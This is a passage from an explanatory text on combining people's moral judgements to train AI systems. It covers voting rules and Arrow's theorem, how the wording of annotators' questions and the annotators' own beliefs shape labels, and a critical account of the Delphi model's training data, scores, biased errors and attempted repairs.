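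When the groups are 90° apart, the majority can report an arrow tilted about 25° away from the minority's, which makes the average point exactly along *a*. The majority then wins every contested case. Neither group can do better by changing only its own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins 100% of contested cases in every equilibrium in which each group settles on a single report. Such an equilibrium does not always exist. With a 30% minority, there is none once the groups are about 155° or more apart, so at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

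Few visitors to the Moral Machine probably misstated their views to sway the result, since no car was going to act on their answers. The danger is greater when respondents know that a system will use their answers and can guess how others will respond, as members of a hospital committee might.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to lie, but in the two-group example it gives the majority everything even when everyone is honest. Another option is to use the weights of one person drawn at random. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report matters only if the person who lied is drawn, and then it hurts that person. A group that makes up 30% of the people wins 30% of contested cases on average. But economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody except the person drawn.

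### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

A hospital could avoid weights altogether and have people vote on the patients. With two patients this is straightforward. With three, suppose that Ana sits on a committee with Ben and Chloe, and that they rank patients A, B and C as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

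Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer B to C. But Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each member's ranking is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever patient gets the kidney, two of the three members would have preferred the same other patient.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take everyone's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and return one collective ranking without cycles. He asked for three things:

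- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No rule satisfies all three. Arrow's theorem is narrower than the conclusion people sometimes draw from it, that there is no such thing as a group's preference. It doesn't apply when there are only two options, as in a single Moral Machine dilemma. It assumes that people may hold any combination of rankings, and cycles disappear if, for example, the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer their own favourite. It also covers only rules that produce a definite ranking from rankings alone. This excludes both drawing a voter at random and averaging weights, which uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. A single set of average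 scores can never produce a cycle, but calculating it requires assuming that a weight of 0.40 means the same for Ana as for Ben.

### Three rules, one kidney

The Borda count does not satisfy Arrow's second condition. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose 100 people rank the three patients. Fifty-five people put A first, B second and C third, and the other 45 put B first, C second and A third.

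| Rule | Calculation | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A beats B and C by 55 to 45 | A |
| Borda count | A 110 points, B 145, C 45 | B |
| Random voter | One person's first choice | A with a 55% chance, B with 45% |

Majority rule gives the 55 what they want, although the other 45 rank A last. B wins under Borda count because everyone ranks B first or second. But if C dies or receives a kidney elsewhere, A beats B by 55 points to 45. The kidney then goes to a different patient, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Noothigattu and colleagues give a similar example with five options and regard such reversals as a serious flaw in a system that will face many different sets of options. Choosing one voter at random to decide avoids the reversal, but two hospitals with identical patients and voters could then reach opposite decisions, which would be hard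 to explain to the family of the patient who lost.

Somebody has to decide whether it matters more to satisfy most people, to avoid what many people strongly oppose, or to give each group its turn, because this arithmetic doesn't show which rule is right.

### Models that vote

In some settings there is time to let each person's model vote. WeBuildAI, which Lee and colleagues described in 2019, did this for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. A few dozen donors, recipient organisations, delivery volunteers and nonprofit staff each compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program fitted a model to each participant's answers. When a donation arrived, the models could rank hundreds of organisations, and Borda count combined the rankings, as Feffer and colleagues note.

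Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that many participants answered as many as 100 questions and that the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. They also found these voters unusually thoughtful. The voters knew the subject and faced real decisions with familiar trade-offs, and if a donation goes to the wrong pantry, the nonprofit can make up for it the following week. The approach is more convincing here than in a crashing car, mostly because the voters and the problem were well suited to it, and a better voting rule wouldn't provide either.

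Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that AI developers in general should draw on social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions. Developers who train systems on human feedback already have to decide whom to ask and how to combine conflicting answers, though they often don't describe this as aggregation. Social choice theory offers decades of work on the consequences of each choice, which is useful even if it doesn't identify a best rule.

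One way to combine people's choices is to train a single model on everyone's answers. If 70% of the answers to a type of dilemma favour one option, the model's average penalty in training is lowest when it gives that option a probability of 0.7. A car that always took the likelier option would then never act on the other 30% of answers. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small model this way on Moral Machine choices, and it predicted 77% of choices in dilemmas it had not been trained on. After adjusting for group size, adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the model's probability of sparing that group by about 12 percentage points. Adding a criminal lowered it by 10, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. The pooled choices therefore produced a model that ranks a homeless person about level with a cat, which probably very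 few respondents would defend.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) looks for fairness across a series of decisions. It tests voting rules on Moral Machine data over 100 rounds of 100 options each, with a model fitted to each country acting as a voter. Proportional rules aim to let a group with 30% of the votes get its way about 30% of the time. This answers Feffer and colleagues' complaint without a lottery. It makes sense for food donations but is hard to accept for crashes, because who dies in one accident might depend on which group of voters got its way in the previous one.

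### Preferences and policy

All these methods assume that the choices are worth combining. Bigman and Gray (2020) dispute this for the Moral Machine in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, arguing that respondents appeared to want cars to treat lives unequally only because every dilemma made them choose whom to kill. Respondents had no way to say that the car should treat both groups equally, as Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* explains, and no aggregation rule can recover an answer that the survey did not allow. The objection fits the kidney experiments, where people who could flip a coin often did. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) published a formal reply to Bigman and Gray.

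The dilemmas are also unrealistic because they specify exactly who is a doctor and who will die, whereas a real car would have only probabilities. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, another survey found that people want the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, even when a different manoeuvre would do more good.

Awad and colleagues concede the lack of realism but say it kept the project manageable. They say policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer, and need not base policy mainly on public preferences. They think the data can help policymakers see where people will resist a rule. For example, a German government commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. The data tell a government that follows this rule that it will have to explain itself if a car spares an old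 man and kills a child.

This is a reasonable defence of a survey, but a much weaker defence of the voting system that three of the same researchers helped to build, because the system's average weights would control a car's actions rather than inform a debate. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and they hope to add legal and ethical principles that take priority over the vote. But under the German rule, a designer would have to remove age, gender, fitness and status from the features. The strongest remaining preferences would be for saving people over animals and more lives over fewer. Respondents around the world share these preferences, and a designer could identify them without fitting 1.3 million models.

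## What annotators are asked, and who they are

No method of combining annotators' answers can make up for asking them the wrong question. Suppose a landlord bans aggressive dogs and wants a program to check photographs of tenants' pets. The developer could ask annotators "does this picture show an aggressive dog?" or "does this dog break the rule against aggressive dogs?" Annotators answer the two questions differently, even though the answers ought to match because the rule bans all aggressive dogs and no others. Developers often treat the questions as interchangeable.

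### Two questions about the same dog

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's pet code and a forum's comment guidelines. Each rule listed three features, any one of which counted as a violation. The pet code, for instance, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

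One group of annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule to these answers, counting a single yes as a violation. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged every item. The paper calls the two sets of answers descriptive and normative labels, but both record what people said, so "factual labels" and "rule labels" are clearer names.

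The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments, and up to 20 for meals and dogs. These averages ignore which group's share was higher. If differences in opposite directions cancel out, the share was higher with factual labels by less than 8 points for clothes and comments and by 15–20 for meals and dogs. Zewe, in *Study*, an MIT news article about the research, reports a range from 8% for dress-code images to 20% for dog images.

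The two groups gave significantly different answers on 37.8% of all the meals, and on 63.3% of the close cases, where the factual labels were divided.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the gap arose because the annotators who saw no rule lacked context, since an outfit that counts as showing a lot of skin in an office may not at a party. They told a third group what the pictures were for, again without giving them the rule, and the gap remained.

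Part of the difference could also come from errors adding up across features. If annotators wrongly tick each of three features 10% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong tick is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But the researchers also compared the features one by one, and for 11 of the 12, people who had read the rule were less likely to tick the feature. Someone who has just allowed a dog has a motive not to tick "aggressive", since that would contradict their verdict, but in a smaller check, asking about the features first made no significant difference to the verdicts.

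Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people decide close calls about violations in the dog owner's favour because wrongly finding a violation may harm the owner, whereas wrongly calling a dog aggressive only misdescribes the dog. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

### A hundred tenants

Suppose 100 tenants each have one dog, and 20 people answer each question about every dog. These numbers are invented, but the average gap of 15.5 points is within the range for the real dog pictures.

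| Tenants | People who see a banned feature | People who say the dog breaks the rule | Majority factual label | Majority rule label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 25 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | Violation | Allowed |
| 35 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Violation | Violation |

A model that perfectly reproduced the majority factual labels would flag 60 tenants for violations, whereas people who judged the rule itself would find 35 in violation. The model would therefore flag 25 tenants over dogs that most people would let them keep.

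If the developer tested the model on more factual labels, its accuracy would be 100%. On rule labels, its accuracy would be 75%, and it would flag 38% (25 ÷ 65) of the tenants whose dogs most people would allow, which is its false positive rate.

Requiring 13 out of 20 people to see a banned feature would solve the developer's problem with the invented dogs, because they fall into three neat groups. But in the experiment, the gap between factual labels and rule labels varied from item to item and sometimes reversed, so no single threshold would reliably turn one into the other.

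### What the wrong labels cost

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each kind of label and tested them on rule labels for items not used in training. For all four rules, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and had a higher false positive rate. In a preliminary analysis of the forum comments, the two kinds of model differed in their predicted rate of violations by 13.5% for comments mentioning men and 14.6% for comments mentioning women.

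On average, using factual labels lowered accuracy about as much as discarding 50–95% of the data or corrupting 20–40% of the labels. On the forum comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by 2.1%, while keeping the small model and switching to rule labels raised it by 5.5%. Results on this dataset varied a good deal between training runs, however. Developers pay far more attention to model and dataset size than to the wording of the question, which looks like a mistake here.

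The problem is probably smaller in everyday use than in the experiment. The researchers picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so their collections may contain more borderline cases than a landlord or a forum moderator normally sees.

Few developers disclose how they obtained their labels, so it is also hard to tell how common the practice is. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that it is standard, and they found factual labels behind systems that check clothing on construction sites, supervise online exams and detect toxic comments. Models that predict reoffending are usually trained on records of rearrest, not annotators' descriptions, so the experiment is weak evidence for the suggestion in Zewe's article that factual labels may make these models too harsh.

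The researchers propose showing annotators the rule and asking them the question the system will have to answer. Developers should also publish the wording they used, and users should at least test a model on rule labels from their own setting. A cheaper possibility is to train on factual labels first and then on a small number of rule labels, but the researchers had not yet tried it.

Annotators took longer over the rule question, so the researchers paid slightly more for it. All the labels in the study cost about $23,800 before tax, or roughly five cents for each person's judgement of an item. Rule labels apply to only one rule, so the bigger expense is replacing them when the rule changes. If the landlord decides to allow large dogs, a developer with factual labels can ignore the answers about size, but one with rule labels has to ask people again. Companies therefore have a strong incentive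 to keep using existing factual labels, and Balagopalan and colleagues think regulation may be necessary to overcome it.

Calling the rule labels correct assumes that the system is meant to reproduce human judgement. A landlord might object that people are too lenient about dogs. Whether people are too lenient is a normative question, but a landlord who wants stricter enforcement should have to say so, rather than get it by accident from the wording of a survey.

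### Whose answers the model learns

Even a well-chosen question leaves some details for annotators to fill in. *Just a strange pic* (2025) points out that people who rate images for "harm to others" typically don't have to specify who the others are. One annotator may think of the general public and another of a particular community.

Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts (five anti-Black, five in African American English and five containing swearing) and then to answer questions about their politics and attitudes. The more an annotator agreed with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation between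 annotators' average ratings. Conservative annotators also found the anti-Black posts less racist.

Annotators' race made a much smaller difference. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected white annotators to find them more offensive. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in that dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

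Sap and colleagues then compared annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used program that rates text for toxicity. For anti-Black posts, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with racism ratings from annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with ratings from those who scored low. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study.

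More recent work finds that the direction of such effects depends on the material. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Liberal, male and more educated annotators tended to give lower ratings, while people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) finds that conservatives tended to label posts about US elections "speculation" less often and "hate speech" more often. Whether members of a targeted group see more harm than outsiders do also depends on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), Asian annotators rated content about Asian people as more toxic than outsiders did, but Black, LGBTQ+ and women annotators rated content about their own groups as less toxic than outsiders did.

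Demographic group is nevertheless a poor predictor of someone's answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three datasets in which many people had judged the same texts. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Two annotators from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when they allowed the traits to interact. However, that variation includes the large differences between mild and alarming requests, which no annotator's background could explain.

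These numbers are compatible with the strong correlation that Sap and colleagues found. They measured people's beliefs about race directly and averaged each person's ratings over several posts on that subject, which removes much of the noise in individual answers.

Weak effects on individuals can still decide a majority label. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another find a post offensive. Two people from the same group agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), only one percentage point more than two people from different groups (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5%). But by majority vote, a large pool of annotators from the first group would label the post offensive, and a large pool from the second would not. Wang and colleagues found something similar with language models. Information about annotators' demographics hardly helped the models predict one person's label, but it improved their estimates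 for whole groups and populations, because personal quirks average out across many people, leaving the tendencies they share.

Sirotkina (2026) argues in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* that a label chosen by majority vote favours whichever group supplies the most annotators. Her data consist of about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, and the identities that divide viewers vary from image to image. A developer who balances annotators by gender may still have too many from one party when an image divides people by party.

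Sap and colleagues note that some developers of hate speech datasets have deliberately picked liberal annotators. That is defensible if liberals are better at recognising hate speech, but whether they are is partly a moral question.

### Verdicts from a forum

Researchers collect moral verdicts from paid annotators and from internet forums, especially Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and commenters decide who is at fault. Paid annotators usually answer without seeing anyone else's label, whereas someone who comments late on a forum post can read hundreds of earlier verdicts first.

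In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information matters. They took 135 dilemmas from the forum, with 54,827 verdicts, and gave two to each of 2,159 participants. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed with them, while a control group chose a topic label for the dilemma. Everyone then answered again.

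The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the participant switched verdicts or became less confident. This happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group and 15.9% among participants who saw how the commenters had split but were given no argument or new fact. Judgements weakened 27.3% of the time when participants learned they were in the minority, compared with 7.9% when they were in the majority. Seeing the split also made some participants more confident, more often when most commenters agreed with them.

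If forum users react in the same way, people in the minority waver and people in the majority grow more confident, so the final count exaggerates the support that the majority verdict would have had if everyone had answered alone. It also contains less information than its size suggests. When *n* verdicts have a correlation of *ρ* with one another because the commenters read the same earlier comments, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent verdicts:

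equivalent independent verdicts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The dilemmas in the study had about 406 verdicts each. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts, those 406 carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Individual mistakes cancel out much less reliably among 19 verdicts than in a large crowd, and a mistake that an early comment has spread to everyone else doesn't cancel out at all.

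The experiment is only indirect evidence about Reddit, because its participants saw a percentage and answered straight away, whereas forum users also read other people's reasons. It is reasonable to change one's mind for a good reason, and a verdict that has survived an argument may be better considered than a first reaction. But a comment copied into a training set doesn't show whether its writer was persuaded or followed the crowd. Researchers who need independent verdicts have to ask for them before showing people anyone else's, as Chen and colleagues did with their first question.

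## Training language models on everyday moral judgements

Many of the situations in Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, also come from r/AmItheAsshole. Delphi's developers assembled this collection of labelled examples from existing datasets, so they never dealt with the original annotators (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*).

### What the Norm Bank contains

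Four datasets supply nearly all of it:

| Dataset | What people contributed | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories, each with a moral and an immoral way to reach the same goal | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Ratings of how offensive social media posts are | 28,242 |
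| ETHICS | Verdicts on short, clear-cut scenarios | 20,948 |

The remaining 28,296 items, from a dataset called Scruples, compare two actions with each other, which the developers treat as a side use.

A rule of thumb is a sentence such as "it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend", which a crowdworker wrote after reading about a situation. Jiang and colleagues made several training items from each rule. They used the action on its own and as a question, each with and without the original situation. They also used the whole rule as a statement to agree with. A program then reversed the rule ("it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend") to produce a statement to reject.

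Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules and 1.45 million items, or roughly five items per rule. The repetition helps a model handle different wordings. But the well-known figure of 1.7 million counts training items, and the number of separate human judgements behind them is several times smaller.

ETHICS tests whether language models can predict moral judgements. Its makers deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and Delphi's developers took only the short scenarios about everyday morality from ETHICS. Excluding divisive subjects keeps the labels consistent, but it means that a high score reflects performance on questions that hardly anyone disputes.

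### From a language model to Delphi

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers first trained T5-11B on questions about common sense to produce a model called UNICORN, and the Delphi team then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank. They reasoned that moral verdicts often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, judging that it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that the child could get an electric shock.

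The extra training stage was sensible, but it made almost no difference to the scores. When Jiang and colleagues trained T5-11B directly on the Norm Bank, its accuracy on good-or-bad verdicts was 93.3%, compared with 93.5% with the extra stage.

For a description or question, Delphi outputs a category (positive, negative, or "discretionary", meaning that the choice is up to the person) and a short phrase, such as "it's irresponsible" for "Driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license". For a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it outputs agreement or disagreement and a phrase such as "no, women can".

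The most informative result is that the model needed little of the Norm Bank to reach most of its accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.9% with 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400 items, and 93.2% with all of them. So few items can cover only a small part of everyday life, so the model must have learned most of what it needed from its earlier training on ordinary text, and the first 1,400 items mainly taught it what sort of answer to give. The rest of the Norm Bank roughly halved the errors, which is a real improvement but a smaller role than "moral textbook", the developers' name for it, suggests.

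### What a match measures

Delphi's headline score of 92.8% comes from crowdworkers' judgements of its answers, not from comparing those answers with the labels. The researchers asked three new crowdworkers per case whether Delphi's phrase was plausible and took the majority's answer. The crowdworkers accepted 91.2% of the verdicts on situations and 94.3% of the responses to statements, and 92.8% is the average of the two. The researchers did not record who these crowdworkers were.

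Plausibility is a fairly low bar, since "it's fine" and "it's nice" could both pass for the same favour to a friend. Scores against the original labels depend heavily on how finely one sorts the verdicts:

| Comparison with the original labels | Delphi | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Situations: positive, discretionary or negative | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Situations: negative or not | 93.5% | 66.1% |
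| Statements: agree or disagree | 98.0% | 50.0% |

Most of Delphi's errors in the first row disappear in the second, so they concern whether an act is good or merely permitted. That difference matters morally because a person may deserve some criticism for declining to do a good deed, but not for declining an optional one. The 98% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because a program produced many of the statements simply by reversing rules.

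Jiang and colleagues contrasted Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, but the two scores were measured differently. GPT-3 was given no examples and wrote no phrases. The researchers calculated which category GPT-3 gave the highest probability and averaged its scores on situations and statements. Delphi would score about 96% by that measure. When GPT-3 was given 30 examples and crowdworkers rated its phrases as they had rated Delphi's, it scored 82.8%.

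GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. The comparison is now dated, and it measured more than moral knowledge, because a general model also had to guess the Norm Bank's conventions, such as when to call something discretionary.

A better test used 259 situations that the researchers wrote by adding context to simple acts. For instance, driving a friend to the airport is "good", but doing it in a stolen car is "bad". Delphi got 88.7% of these right. GPT-3 got 75.4% with three examples and, surprisingly, only 72.6% with thirty. The 16-point lead reported in the later article is over GPT-3's lower score. Whenever the added context shifted people's verdict, Delphi's shifted in the same direction, but the size of the shift matched only 74.5% of the time. This is good evidence that Delphi does more than react to single words. But the researchers chose these cases themselves, and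 members of the public came up with more inventive ones.

### Poor people, left hands and genocide

The developers put Delphi online in October 2021, and people sent it more than four million queries. Some of its answers were racist or sexist. To measure the problem, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 prompts, such as "poor people have the right to own property".

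Delphi denied a right in 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. The rate was 6.1% for descriptions of social class and wealth, where poor and homeless people fared worst. It was 3.0% for continents and regions of origin and 1.8% for countries, including North Korea and Iran. Delphi denied no rights based on gender or sexual orientation.

Some of these denials may not be prejudice. The statement that people from North Korea have the right to free expression is false if it describes the law they live under and true if it describes what they are owed. When the researchers added the word "should" to remove this ambiguity, the rate of denials fell to 0.2%, or about 16 prompts. Those 16 are harder to excuse. The low average is not very reassuring either, because Delphi's perfect record on gender doesn't help homeless people.

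Delphi's accuracy on the norms of other cultures was uneven. It correctly labelled a greeting kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive.

Delphi made its strangest errors when people attached a good consequence to an atrocity. For example, it accepted "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes each answer as a statistical amalgam of opinions about verbally similar situations, which probably explains this error. In everyday conversation, "if it creates jobs" nearly always counts in favour of something, and few people write down that genocide is wrong even if it creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Norm Bank has too few cases in which an act has both harms and benefits.

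### Repair by more data

For the first repair, the developers took 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. They showed each query and Delphi's answer to at least three annotators and asked them to correct the answer if it was wrong. They then trained Delphi+ on the corrections and the Norm Bank. Delphi+ denied rights in 0.7% of the human-rights prompts, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. When the prompts included "should", the rate fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. Accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed practically the same.

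Jiang and colleagues present this as an approximation of a top-down constraint because they selected the queries with justice in mind. But the verdicts still came from crowdworkers, so the method can only correct prejudices that most of them don't share. Showing them Delphi's answer first may also have discouraged some corrections, much as learning the majority's verdict made Chen and colleagues' participants waver.

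### Repair by written principles

The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds moral rules. The researchers took ten from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. Gert tried to set down the morality that most thoughtful people use implicitly. The researchers say they used his rules as a demonstration, not an endorsement, and that other rules could replace them.

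Take "mass genocide for greater good", a query that Delphi got wrong. The hybrid handles it in four steps:

1. A language model rephrases the query, and a parser splits it into parts, here "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi gives a verdict on the query, each paraphrase and each part. Separately, another model lists likely causes and effects of the event, and a program searches that list for words connected with Gert's rules and derives further verdicts from them.
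3. The program marks every pair of verdicts that clash. Two paraphrases mean the same thing, for example, so they should not get opposite verdicts.
4. An optimiser decides which verdicts to throw out, and the rest vote.

In the last step, each verdict the optimiser keeps earns its weight, and each clash earns one point if the optimiser throws out at least one of the two verdicts:

score = Σ weights of the verdicts kept + number of clashes removed

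Delphi's verdicts on the query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. The following version of the researchers' example uses fewer rules than theirs and assumes, for illustration, that Delphi's first verdict clashes with four others:

| What the verdict is about | Verdict | Weight | Clashes with the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass genocide for greater good | Acceptable | 3 | |
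| Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good | Bad | 3 | Yes |
| Mass genocide in the name of the greater good | Bad | 3 | Yes |
| Mass genocide | Bad | 1 | Yes |
| Achieve a greater good | Good | 1 | No |
| The rule "do not kill" | Bad | 1 | Yes |

Keeping all six verdicts scores 12, the sum of the weights. Throwing out the first loses 3 points but gains 4 by removing four clashes, so the score is 9 + 4 = 13. Throwing out the four verdicts that clash with it would score only 4 + 4 = 8. The optimiser therefore discards the first verdict, which was Delphi's original answer, and four of the five remaining verdicts condemn genocide.

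A simple vote among all six would have reached the same result, by four to two. Most of the correction here comes from paraphrasing the question, since Delphi's answers to both paraphrases were correct. In this example, the optimiser adds a record of which verdict it rejected and why, so a person can trace an error to its source and change a rule.

The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public website and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. This is a modest gain for the added complexity. A single rule has a third of the weight of Delphi's own verdict on the query, so even "do not kill" can be overridden. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on cases that annotators had labelled. The rules therefore have only as much influence as helped the system agree with the annotators, whereas in Rawls's reflective equilibrium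 a principle can overturn a judgement that nearly everyone shares.

### Description and prescription

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that no repair of this sort would be enough, and that such systems are "unsafe at any accuracy". They point out that a model like Delphi can at most reproduce the judgements that the people who labelled its data held at the time. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of their critique, adds that Delphi's name, which alludes to the Greek oracle, suggests something much grander.

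They mainly argue that Delphi is a normative system, although its developers describe it otherwise. A verdict ranks some actions above others, so anything that issues verdicts on new cases creates or reinforces norms. A survey of moral opinion can report that people disagree, but a system that must output one verdict per case has to treat one view as correct, in practice the most common view among its annotators.

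Talat and colleagues call it a category error to average moral judgements the way one averages a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, where there is a true weight to find. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those views as common sense. Societies have abandoned such views, including the defence of slavery, because dissenters argued with the majority, but people can't argue with a model's parameters. It is also unclear who is responsible for the model's judgements, since the crowdworkers don't know what the system does with their labels and the developers can say that the opinions aren't theirs.

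Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi predicts people's moral judgements and doesn't prescribe a moral truth, and that it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. After the early controversy, they changed the website to make clear that Delphi was only a research demonstration. They also think their critics overstate moral disagreement, since researchers in comparative law, anthropology and psychology have all found important similarities between people's moral systems.

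Jiang and colleagues are right that predicting a verdict is not the same as endorsing it. But Delphi's output for ignoring a phone call is "it's rude", with no mention of who thinks so. A label such as "most of our annotators would call this rude" would have made their defence much stronger. The defence also fails once another program acts on the output. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for a story generator, and some of them also worked on a project that used it to steer a game-playing program away from harmful actions. In these uses, Delphi's predictions determine what the program does, and the people using them have also assumed that programs ought to do what these annotators would approve of.

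That premise may be acceptable for a story generator. Talat and colleagues' argument is weaker in such cases than its title phrase implies, because the harm a system can do depends on its use, and it matters little whether a character in a short story is kind. Their alternative is to build in particular safeguards rather than teach the machine ethics, much as carmakers fit seat belts. This is good advice for a machine with a narrow job, but it is harder to follow for a chatbot that people ask about their marriages.

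They also object that many of the judgements in the data aren't moral. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", and for drinking coffee while pregnant, "you shouldn't". The developers reply that they deliberately included a wide range of social norms, because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral norms and conventions. Even if that finding is right, it doesn't apply to the soy allergy example, which involves neither a moral norm nor a convention.

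### Whose principles Delphi learned

If Delphi can handle new cases, it must have learned some general patterns. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) looked for them. They took questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook, rewrote each item as several prompts, and entered them on Delphi's public website.

Delphi's answers put personal autonomy ahead of religion and community. They gave the most weight to care and fairness, and the least to loyalty. On a scale of utilitarian views, its answers agreed with every item on treating all people's welfare as equal and with none on harming someone for the greater good. Earlier studies associate roughly this outlook with young, educated, liberal Americans, who are also common among the crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

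The resemblance is suggestive, but the questionnaires are hard to use on a machine. Delphi agreed with practically every statement in one section, so Fraser and colleagues had to score how reliably it rejected mild denials such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history". Some differences between its scores may therefore reflect how it handles words like "rarely".

Delphi's judgements of stories also conflicted with the principles in its questionnaire answers. It judged it acceptable to divert a runaway streetcar to kill one worker instead of five, although its answers had rejected every questionnaire item that justified harm for a greater good. It judged it wrong for a family to eat their dog after a car had killed it, a harmless act that people who put autonomy first tend to tolerate. It also judged 11 of 16 breaches of convention to be wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.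 People are inconsistent too, but Fraser and colleagues cite the reply that an algorithm is a policy, not a person, and a policy that depends on phrasing is hard to defend.

Developers' choices can greatly change a model's moral judgements, as Delphi's answers on abortion show. An early version responded to "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", and a later version responded with "it's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal. Legal and moral acceptability are different questions, but neither of Delphi's answers reflects this division in opinion.

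The developers still reply that Delphi describes judgements, but they have narrowed the claim about whose judgements it describes. In the preprint they wrote of predicting "people's ethical judgments", whereas in the 2025 article they refer to the judgements of US participants and concede that these come from a limited part of the population. This is a fair answer to the charge that Delphi misrepresents humanity. Fraser and colleagues' objection still applies to the narrower claim, because a single verdict per case poorly describes a group whose members disagree.

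### How current assistants learn moral verdicts

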